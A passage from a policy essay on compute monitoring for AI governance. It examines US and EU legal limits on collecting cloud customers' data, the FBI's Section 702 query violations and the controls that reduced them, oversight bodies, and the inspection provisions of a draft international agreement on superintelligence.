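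The accuracy of the meters also matters. This customer finished about 2 percent below the limit. If the meters could be wrong by 3 percent, even a flawless proof about their readings would not show whether the customer had complied, and the monitor would have to ask for more information.

### Chips outside the system

A proof about declared chips does not cover undeclared ones. Suppose the same customer also trained the model on 2,000 H100s in an unregistered building, for the same time and at the same efficiency. The model's real total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, above the limit, but everything the customer had proved about the 8,000 declared chips would still be true. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared hardware out of their design.

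Finding undeclared chips takes older methods: sales records, inspections, satellite images and informants. Shavit included supply-chain tracking for this reason. A government can learn only a yes-or-no answer about a customer's workload, but a chip registry is useful only if it lists who holds each chip and where. The better the cryptography hides what declared chips are doing, the more a monitor will depend on the registry being complete.

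## Legal limits on monitoring

A chip registry will be complete only if governments can compel companies to report to it. The law gives governments that power but limits it. In the United States, the main limits are constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and forced speech. In the European Union, they are privacy rights and data protection law. No court in either place appears to have ruled on compute monitoring, so lawyers have to argue from cases about phones, hotels, bank records and email.

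### The cloud rule proposed in January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American compute providers to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report would have disclosed the training run and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

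*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, uses this proposal to test how far monitoring can legally go. Under the proposal, a provider would report a model only if it met two conditions. First, the model had to meet a technical criterion, such as being a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Second, it had to be able to help with malicious activity, such as flooding a website with traffic or generating misinformation. The department did not explain how to determine whether a model met the second condition and left the decision to the Secretary of Commerce.

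The second condition is much harder for a provider to assess than the first. A provider can count chip-hours from its own billing records, but even a developer has to test a model to find out what it can do. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot even confirm that a particular test took place, according to Heim and colleagues. A provider with a duty to report capabilities would therefore have to open the customer's files or guess. If it guessed, the safest course would be to report every large foreign run.

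President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had ordered the training reports. The proposed identity checks on foreign customers were based on an order from his first term, which the revocation did not affect, but the department does not appear to have issued a final version of either requirement. The November 2026 export rule covers some of the same customers by putting duties on chip sellers.

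### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government and those acting for it. It doesn't apply to a provider that inspects customers' files for its own reasons. US appeals courts use several tests to decide when a company is acting as a government agent, and the most relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files, because no law had compelled the scan.

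Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents either, since it covered only training runs they knew about. This seems right if "knowledge" has its everyday meaning, but under the broader export-law standard a provider might have felt obliged to look for such runs. A law that ordered providers to inspect customers' models would be much more likely to make the providers agents. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers already inspect customers' models, so they would struggle to claim a business reason for doing so.

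The government can generally look without a warrant at what a private company has already examined, but no further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. Two other appeals courts have taken the opposite view. Under *Wilson*, an alarm from a workload classifier would not entitle officials to open the customer's files without a warrant. If a human reviewer opened those files to check for a false alarm, however, officials could then be allowed to see them without one, so reviewers should start with bills and power traces.

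### Encrypted files and the third-party doctrine

The government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Lu argues that cloud customers have such an expectation in encrypted files. Some lower courts have compared encryption to a locked or opaque container, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys.

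Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, rejected this comparison in 2001, arguing that encryption is more like writing in code or in a foreign language, which the amendment has not historically protected. His critics reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas usually no more than two people hold an encryption key. The dispute matters less for compute monitoring than it first appears, because even if Kerr is right that decrypting a text is not a search, officials would first need a separate legal basis to obtain the files from the provider.

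The government's best argument about that step is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialed phone numbers in 1979. Lu accepts that it probably covers chip-hours, usage logs and payment details, because providers record these for ordinary business purposes. She argues that it doesn't cover the contents of customers' files. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of phone location records, which reveal a great deal about a person's life and nobody really chooses to share.

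### What *Chatrie* changes

The U.S. Supreme Court took this reasoning further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's location records of phones within 150 meters of the scene. Google gave them anonymous data, then more data about a shorter list of phones, and finally three names. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of these records was a search, although users had switched on location tracking and Google held the data. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

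*Chatrie* strengthens the protection of customers' files. The majority compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), this comparison lays the groundwork for protecting many kinds of personal data in the cloud. Lu wrote before the decision and relied heavily on encryption, but a customer may now have a good claim to privacy in unencrypted files too. However, the Court was discussing individuals, not companies with model weights.

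*Chatrie* probably adds little protection for billing records. The cases on bank records and dialed numbers are still good law, as WilmerHale notes, and a monthly total of chip-hours closely resembles a bank record.

Telemetry is harder to classify. A chip that reports once a second produces 86,400 sets of readings a day, compared with about 720 daily records of a phone's location by Google. But the Court was concerned that location data reveals visits to homes, doctors and political meetings, while power draw mainly reveals a company's engineering. In a closer case from 2018, a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. It found the search reasonable because the city was running a utility and not looking for crimes, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access might change the result.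 A compute monitor would take readings far more often and would be looking for violations, but it would operate in commercial buildings, where the expectation of privacy is weaker.

*Chatrie* also leaves open whether police may search everyone in a database to find a suspect. Compute monitoring similarly screens all large customers to find one violator. Two justices would have ruled the robbery search unreasonable because officers could demand more data at the later stages without a judge's approval. WilmerHale reports that the police first sought further data on all 19 devices and settled for nine only because Google insisted. If lower courts agree with those two justices, a monitor that moves from usage totals to protected files may need a judge's approval for each step.

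These protections are weakest for the customers the 2024 proposal was about. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's home in Mexico from a search by US agents. An appeals court later applied similar reasoning to a foreigner's emails collected inside the United States. A company in Singapore might therefore have no constitutional objection to a search that an American company could challenge.

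### Business inspections

A regulatory inspection of a business can be lawful without a criminal warrant. The leading recent case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests and show the register to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement to show the register on demand because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision maker. The hotels did not dispute the duty to keep the register. Police could still use an administrative subpoena, which does not require probable cause but lets the hotel challenge it before handing over the register.

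The decision in *Patel* suggests a workable design for compute monitoring, in which a law requires providers to keep billing and ownership records and hand them over after a written order, with perhaps ten working days to object. Fining a provider for refusing to open its records on the spot would be much riskier legally. The Court allows surprise inspections of "closely regulated" businesses, but it said in *Patel* that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car scrapyard. Data centers are unlikely to qualify unless Congress regulates them far more closely than it does now.

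*Patel* protects hotels, not their guests. Likewise, a data center's customers cannot rely on the operator's right to refuse if the operator willingly hands over its records. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 fills part of this gap by generally forbidding cloud providers to give customer records to the government without legal process. A subpoena is enough for names and payment details, but WilmerHale notes that the statute already requires a warrant for stored content. Congress can change these protections, however, including by writing an exception into a compute monitoring law.

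### Terms of service and forced speech

Providers might try to avoid the search question by getting consent in their terms of service. Courts disagree on whether this works. One held that a Microsoft user had consented to scans of his cloud folders by accepting terms that allowed them. Another held in 2010 that customers kept their expectation of privacy in email even though the provider had reserved a right to access it. Kerr argues that terms of service should not decide Fourth Amendment rights. The terms of the three largest cloud providers leave customers in control of their data, so Lu doubts that accepting them amounts to consent. A provider could change its terms, but a customer with nowhere else to rent 8,000 chips would have little choice but to agree.

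Providers themselves could object to reporting requirements under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The government can generally require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to report. A requirement to report chip-hours should easily pass this test. Lu argues that a requirement to give an opinion on whether a model could help criminals may not, because the provider could not support that judgment. This is plausible, but banks have long had to judge which transactions are suspicious, and a court might see little difference.

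Lu goes further and argues that forcing a provider to write software that decrypts customers' data is compelled speech. US courts have treated some encryption code as protected expression, mostly in cases about academics who wanted to publish it. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI demanded software to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on the question. Critics reply that code which only performs a function is not speech. This objection is partly persuasive, since a decryption tool instructs a machine and the public may never see it. Lu answers that encryption also expresses a provider's public promises about privacy. This is the weakest step in her argument, although there would be strong practical reasons not to weaken every customer's encryption to find a few violators.

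Lu's distinction is still useful. It separates objective figures that providers already hold, such as computing power used and the length of a training run, from customers' content and subjective judgments about it. Lu acknowledges that regulators who collect only the objective figures are on safer ground but learn less about danger, because easily measured figures may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

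### Data centers in US intelligence law

A data center may also have to give information to intelligence agencies, regardless of what a monitoring law allows. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies compel "electronic communication service providers" to turn over the communications of foreigners abroad. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies do not need a warrant for each target.

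According to the law firm ZwillGen (2023), the court that supervises this program ruled in 2022 that an unnamed company did not meet the definition of a provider, and a review court issued a related opinion in 2023. Congress responded in April 2024 by extending the definition to other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. In the Congressional Record (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "technical modification" to fill an intelligence gap.

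The widened definition became associated with data centers because the New York Times reported that the unnamed company ran a data center for cloud computing. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for surveillance reform, argues that the government chose broad wording to avoid revealing which type of company it meant. EFF, a digital rights group, warned that the wording might cover landlords and maintenance workers. Congress excluded some places, including homes and restaurants, but it is hard to read the definition, even narrowly, as excluding a data center that stores customers' communications.

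The law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026), and then to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). Congress then let it lapse. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) explains that the expiry covered all of Title VII of the act, which contains both Section 702 and the widened definition.

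Collection has continued because a court approval from March 2026 outlasts the statute. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the approval's end date as March 17, 2027. Companies must still comply with demands or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The wider definition presumably still applies to these demands. In mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defense bill. A separate bill would extend Section 702 for four years but repeal the wider definition.

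A promise that a monitor will receive only chip-hours does not limit what an intelligence agency may demand from the same data center under Section 702, which is not a compute monitoring law. The proposed warrant requirement would not help foreign customers, since it would apply only to searches for Americans' communications. Encryption would help if only the customer held the keys, because the provider could not hand over the files in readable form.

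### Necessity and proportionality in the EU

Under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure that interferes with privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and have benefits proportionate to the intrusion. A government that wanted second-by-second telemetry would therefore have to explain why monthly totals of chip-hours were not enough.

The Court of Justice has enforced this strictly against mass retention of communications data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed governments to order general retention only for a limited time, under independent review, and when they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. Retention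 aimed at particular groups or places is easier to justify.

A rule for customers above a high compute threshold looks more like targeted retention. A rule that covered every cluster, or made chatbot companies store all their users' traffic, would be much closer to what the Court has rejected. The comparison is limited because the rulings concern private individuals' communications, and a company's chip-hours do not show who communicated with whom.

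The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects living people, not companies, but it would still cover data about a customer's named owners and contact staff, many IP addresses, and any personal data in training files. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public. Ownership checks can continue under that ruling, but a monitor could not simply publish what it found.

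The EU AI Act places its training-compute duties on model developers, not data centers. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it when they no longer need it. A compute monitor would need limits like these. The European Commission can still request access to general-purpose models, including source code, when it evaluates them.

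### Purpose limitation

Purpose limitation, a central principle of the GDPR, bars anyone who collects data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. A provider that collects an engineer's contact details for billing could not freely pass them to a monitor. It would need another legal basis, such as a statute that requires the transfer and meets the necessity test.

US law has no equivalent general rule. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal agencies' use of personal records, but it covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't protect corporate customers. The census statute is a better model for a compute monitor. It forbids the use of individual answers for anything but statistics and makes unlawful disclosure a crime. A monitoring statute could likewise limit the use of chip-hour records to enforcing one named threshold and forbid passing them to tax,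 immigration or trade officials. It should also bar their use as evidence in unrelated cases, because officials can easily ignore a purpose rule if breaking it has no consequences.

A legal limit on monitoring lasts only as long as the legislature keeps it. Congress suspended the confidentiality of the census during the Second World War, and the Census Bureau then gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. Deleting monitoring records early protects customers from later changes in the law as well as from data theft.

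### Trade secrets and conflicting laws

Trade secret law mostly restricts what a regulator does with a secret after receiving it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the US government may owe compensation if it discloses commercial data that it had promised by law to keep confidential. Federal employees who reveal trade secrets without authorization can also face criminal charges. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves governments free to require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities. A customer that wants to keep its training methods from the monitor therefore needs a narrow list of required data as well as a confidentiality clause.

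A provider with customers in several countries may face conflicting orders. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though other grounds for a transfer may exist. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when that would break EU or member-state law. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval.

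Suppose US officials order an American company to produce a German customer's usage logs from its data center in Frankfurt. The company may break European law if it complies and American law if it refuses. Keeping the logs in Germany and sending only a signed yes-or-no answer would reduce the conflict, but even that answer is information about the customer, so governments would still need an agreement that permits the exchange.

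### Likely treatment of each kind of data

The table assumes a new monitoring statute and a business customer. It gives the most likely outcome and not settled law.

| What the monitor demands | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and bills | Probably lawful, if the provider can object before a penalty | Probably lawful if necessary for a stated purpose |
| Customer's identity and owners | Probably lawful with a subpoena or a reporting duty | Lawful if necessary; the GDPR covers named people |
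| Chip telemetry and detailed power readings | Unsettled; finer readings and use in prosecutions raise the risk | Harder to justify if chip-hours would do |
| Network addresses and traffic logs | Weak constitutional protection in most cases | Strong protection where they identify people; general retention rarely allowed |
| Opinion on a model's capabilities | Open to a forced-speech challenge | No such duty on data centers under the AI Act; a new one would have to be proportionate |
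| Code, training data and model weights | Probably needs a warrant in a criminal case; weaker protection for foreigners abroad | Possible for AI Act evaluations of a developer; routine access through a data center would be hard to justify |
| A tool to decrypt all customers' data | Strong objections, but no decisive ruling | Very hard to justify as proportionate |

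## Oversight of the people and bodies that monitor

Legal limits on a monitor protect customers only if someone notices violations. Customers can rarely detect these themselves, because they don't see who looks up their records. The best evidence on catching misuse comes from surveillance agencies, whose overseers have counted improper searches for years, and from arms inspectorates, which have to enter sites that hold other people's secrets.

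### How a monitor can go wrong

People who run monitoring systems sometimes misuse them for personal reasons. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency told Congress of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems, several of them to spy on partners. With compute records, the motive is more likely to be money. An employee who sees that a developer's 8,000-chip training run has stopped early could sell the news or trade on it. An outsider who stole the whole database could do the same with everything in it.

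A government could also misuse monitoring by handing usage records to its tax office, or by ordering close scrutiny of a company whose owner supports the opposition. The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator relies so heavily on an industry for staff and expertise that it stops checking the industry properly. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other.

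Companies in a position to monitor data center computing have conflicts of interest because of their other business. Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop AI models and also rent computing power to companies with competing models, so a provider could use what it learns from monitoring a rival to time its own releases. Nvidia sells chips to competing companies and has invested in some of them, so the telemetry it collects for location checks could also help it set prices or choose investments.

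The European Commission suspected Amazon of using private data about independent sellers to guide its own competing shop, and in 2022 Amazon made a binding commitment not to do so. A rule on compute monitoring could likewise bar a provider's sales and model-building teams from seeing the monitoring data. The provider would still need its billing records, so an outsider would have to check who opened them.

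### One request, step by step

Suppose the monitor has flagged a customer, and an analyst wants the detailed power readings that the provider has kept. A scheme with good internal controls would handle the request like this:

1. The provider collects the readings and keeps them. The analyst's office has only a customer number and a total of chip-hours.
2. The analyst writes down, before seeing anything, which rule the customer may have broken and why the readings would help.
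3. Someone in a different office approves or refuses the request.
4. The system records the request, the reason, both names and the decision, including a refusal.
5. If the analyst later wants the customer's files, a judge or an independent commissioner must also agree.
6. A separate enforcement office decides on any penalty, and the customer can challenge its decision.
7. An outside inspector examines a sample of the records and can suspend an analyst's access.

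When separate offices handle collection, analysis and penalties, no single employee can choose a target, gather the evidence and punish the customer. This separation works poorly if all three offices answer to a manager who wants a particular result. Staff therefore need a way to report misuse directly to the inspector, with legal protection for their jobs and permission to show the inspector confidential records. Penalties for misuse should range from loss of access for carelessness to prosecution for theft.

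The access log must be out of its users' control. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the system sends the newest hash to the inspector each hour, staff can still tamper with the log, but the inspector can detect it. Ansari recommends the same standard for AI hardware, arguing that inspectors need evidence of tampering more than they need equipment that nobody can break.

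### The FBI's improper searches

Section 702 surveillance of foreigners also collects messages from Americans in contact with the targets. FBI staff can search the collected messages by an American's name or phone number. They must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and avoid retrieving more than they need.

For years, many searches failed this test. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists improper searches for members of Congress, people arrested during the 2020 protests, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

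The table combines the inspector general's figures with the 2025 total from Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans' data | Reviewed searches that failed the legal test |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Not given |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | About 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not given |
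| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not given |

Multiplying the two columns would not give the number of improper searches, because in the earlier years reviewers examined only some searches and did not choose them to be representative. The 2021 total is also unusual because most of that year's increase came from bulk searches in one investigation of foreign hackers.

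Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, found most of the violations. They had to report each one to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the program. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the Fourth Amendment. The department reported that in three months the FBI had made no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime, which the court said "strains credulity".

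### Which controls helped

The FBI and Congress introduced many changes between 2019 and 2024, so the inspector general could not measure the effect of each. There is still good evidence for some of them. FBI systems once included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, and many staff searched it unintentionally. In 2021 the FBI reversed the default, and searches fell steeply immediately afterwards. A compute provider could easily do something similar by leaving telemetry out of ordinary customer lookups.

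A second person's approval helped most with bulk search jobs, where one bad decision can affect thousands of people. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from these jobs between 2019 and 2021. They found two such searches after September 2023, when every bulk job began to require a lawyer's approval.

The FBI took several attempts to get its staff to give written reasons for their searches. At first, staff could pick a reason from a menu, but the court doubted that this was enough. The FBI then required them to write their own, but some found ways to read the results without giving any reason. Since 2023, staff have had to write the reason before the search runs.

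In the year after Congress tightened the law in April 2024, reviewers checked 9,089 searches for Americans' data and found 127 that broke a rule. Of these, 68 failed the legal test itself, 37 of them because of typing errors. That is a large improvement, though the inspector general relied on the reviewers' judgments without re-examining individual searches.

The count also omitted unlogged searches. One FBI system had a filter that let users pick a person who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The software did not treat this as a search, so it required no approval and kept no record. The reviewing lawyers, who cannot use the system but sometimes watch FBI staff use it, learned of the filter in August 2024. The FBI switched it off in early 2025 and later restored it with proper logging.

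The reviewers thought most of the unlogged searches had probably met the legal test, because each one narrowed an earlier search, but they had no records to check this against. Goitein (2026), in testimony to Congress, called the gap "an enormous caveat" to the reported improvement, and an article in Just Security criticized the months-long delay before the FBI disabled the filter. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says a newer court opinion shows that similar violations have continued, and that the 2025 totals for the FBI and two other agencies are incomplete.

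A tamper-proof log would not have helped here, because it protects only what the software records. An inspector of a compute monitor should therefore occasionally sit beside its analysts and compare their actions with the log.

The rules against political targeting have a different kind of gap. The FBI's deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists, and the 2024 law bars political appointees from the approval process. The FBI counts only its director as a political appointee. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the bureau classed his appointment as a career one, as it had for earlier deputies. The inspector general found no breach of the ban. Still, a rule meant to keep politics out of approvals should depend on how approvers get and keep their jobs, which a job classification does not reliably show.

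### A board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent, five-seat US agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. It can examine secret records and publish advice, but it cannot order an agency to stop. Its advice sometimes leads to action. In 2023 it recommended that the FBI try automated checks on Section 702 searches. Congress then required a study of technology for near-real-time monitoring, and the intelligence agencies delivered it in July 2025.

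In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), one of whom, Travis LeBlanc, had three years left to serve. Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. The sole remaining member, Beth Williams, said that work continued on a limited "sub-quorum" basis, according to Privacy Daily's *Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025).

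LeBlanc and another removed member, Edward Felten, sued and won in May 2025. The judge saw a substantial public interest in independent oversight while Congress debated surveillance powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned*. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Even if the two members finally won, the board could not recover the work it had missed.

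The loss also matters abroad. In an interview with Just Security, LeBlanc said European confidence in the current arrangement for sending personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's reports. Foreign data center customers would have the same reason to doubt an American compute monitor if its overseers could be fired for criticizing it.

### Britain's judges

Britain gives its main overseer more power and better protection. For the most intrusive kinds of surveillance, a warrant needs approval from a government minister and then from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In urgent cases the commissioner can decide afterwards. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads the judicial commissioners and runs inspections of how agencies use their powers. Apart from special cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence, the prime minister can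 remove a commissioner only if both houses of Parliament agree. Commissioners serve renewable three-year terms, which still gives the government some influence.

This system has failed as well. In early 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, told the commissioner that it had lost control of how staff copied and deleted some of the data it had collected under warrants. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had held data unlawfully for years and that its senior managers had known of the risk well before they reported it. Judges had approved warrants based on assurances that proved wrong. Judges who approve warrants in advance depend on the facts they are given, so later inspections need people who can examine the computer systems themselves.

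For a compute monitor, the British model would suit requests for files and detailed telemetry. It would be excessive for a monthly chip-hour total.

### When powers and safeguards expire

An expiry date is useful because it forces a legislature to reconsider a power it might otherwise forget. When Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2018, it required special search procedures and a record of every search for an American. In 2024 it also required approval before each such search. The program's supporters had to accept these limits to get it renewed.

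The same law, passed in 2024, required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for Americans' data, but only until April 20, 2026 at the latest. DOJ OIG urged the department to continue the audits regardless. The surveillance power has lapsed, but collection continues under an earlier court approval. To avoid this gap, a compute monitoring law should end its collection powers on a fixed date, along with any approvals made under them, and require audits until the monitor has deleted the data.

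### Inspectors with access to secrets

International inspectors pose a further problem because they may work for a rival government. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates handle this partly through rules on staff. A country can refuse an individual inspector proposed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency must protect the commercial and industrial secrets it learns, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

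Some treaties also limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and let inspectors see only a few rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is obeying the treaty. Lawyers call this managed access. No country had demanded a challenge inspection by 2025, so there is little evidence of how well managed access works in one.

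Inspectors can sometimes monitor a site without entering its buildings. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors continuously watched the gates of certain former missile factories. They could weigh large vehicles leaving the site and in some cases x-ray them, but could not enter the buildings. At nuclear sites, the IAEA relies heavily on equipment, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspectors would learn much less from watching gates or camera footage at a data center, because someone can send a forbidden model out by cable and the transfer looks like any other traffic.

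A monitoring body can be misused for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used a United Nations weapons inspection mission in Iraq during the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Governments had lent the mission much of its staff. The UN replaced it that year with a body whose inspectors were UN employees.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

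Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. It would stop the development of AI far more capable than people, and its inspection powers are among the broadest proposed for computing.

Article VII requires "continuous on-site verification" at every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. Methods can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, repeat runs of declared jobs, and devices that switch chips off remotely. If inspectors cannot confirm what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off. Sensitive sites, such as military data centers, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

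A technical body would coordinate the work under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold, and could examine all the training code and data.

The draft restrains the inspectors in several ways. Staff of the technical body would see training data under supervision, with their access logged and the data protected against copying, and inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. A challenge inspection would need the consent of both council members, and a country would face at most 20 a year. Both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection would have to approve the team.

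These limits do much less to control where the information goes afterwards. Article X requires inspectors on a challenge inspection to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it requires the technical body to give everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, unfiltered, for use in verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. A Japanese or French company would therefore have to trust two foreign governments with whatever the technical body learned about it.

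Enforcement against the two leading members would be weak as well. Any country could complain about misuse, but the council acts by consensus, so either member could block a finding against itself. Companies have no right to complain. The whistleblower rules offer asylum to informants and their families, but they mainly concern hidden chips and forbidden research. They might also cover an inspector who reports a colleague for stealing secrets, because the agreement makes confidentiality a duty too. The draft should state explicitly that they do, and set a penalty for the theft.

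Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks but consider it worth taking to prevent human extinction. They propose sharing so much partly because neither government is likely to accept a treaty it cannot verify for itself. An independent panel could still review the technical body's access logs and report misuse to every member, without requiring either power to give up its own checks.

### Delay, cost and the number of sites

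This oversight takes time. FBI staff told the inspector general that requests for politically sensitive searches could wait weeks or months for a decision. Witnesses also feared that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and the threat of discipline were discouraging legitimate searches, though none of those who ran searches said they had held back themselves. According to The Record, only 28 percent of searches in 2025 returned any Section 702 information, so an analyst may well decide that another search is not worth the effort.

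Other evidence suggests that the burden is manageable. At least one mid-sized FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search since 2023, including searches about foreigners, and its staff said the lawyers were coping. Some of the review work was duplicated, since an FBI audit office and the Justice Department's lawyers both reviewed every search for Americans' data. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers continue these reviews and that the audit office, which had more than a dozen vacancies, look at other things.

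The number of cases to review matters more than the number of layers of oversight. Reviewing 9,089 searches in a year means about 25 a day, but reviewing the 2021 total would have meant more than 8,000 a day. The hypothetical compute monitor raises 518 flags a year, or about two each working day, so a second official and an outside inspector could easily look at every one.

Supporters of compute monitoring also reply that thresholds keep the number of sites small, but this holds only if the threshold is high. A cluster needs about 3,800 H100s to perform 10^25 operations in three months at 34 percent utilization, so a million chips could fill at most about 260 such clusters, fewer than the 700 or so nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. At the draft treaty's limit, the same million chips could form nearly 59,000 clusters of 17. To reduce the number of sites, Scher and colleagues propose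 moving small clusters into larger shared facilities, where the clusters' owners would use them remotely. A university would keep its computing power but lose control of the building, and its researchers would work under continuous inspection.

Urgent cases need a separate procedure, because a six-week training run could finish before a slow approval arrives. US law lets FBI staff skip prior approval when a search could help prevent death or serious injury. A compute monitor could have a similar exception, provided the analyst records the reason at the time and a judge reviews it within days. If the judge disagrees, the monitor should delete what it obtained and tell the customer.

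## What to publish and what to keep secret

If an inspector reports misuse only to the monitor's own managers, the public can't learn of it. But the monitor can't publish everything the inspector sees, because the files contain customers' secrets and details that would help someone evade detection. The monitor could instead give each audience only the information it needs.

| Audience | What it should receive | What this achieves | Main risk |
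|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Legal basis, data fields, thresholds, retention periods, yearly totals, error rates, appeals and misuse | Outsiders can judge the scheme and compare one year with the next | Small numbers can identify a customer |
| A monitored customer | Its own records, any flags, and who received them | The customer can correct mistakes | A real violator learns that it is under suspicion |
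| The auditor | Individual cases, detection settings and access logs | Someone independent can check the published figures | A leak would expose many customers at once |
| The legislature | The public report and a confidential annex on settings, intelligence use and serious incidents | Lawmakers can change or end the scheme | Members may learn of a problem they cannot discuss |

In 2011, US senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining it. The public learned only in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the government was using the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. A compute monitor should therefore publish its interpretation of the law as well as the law itself.

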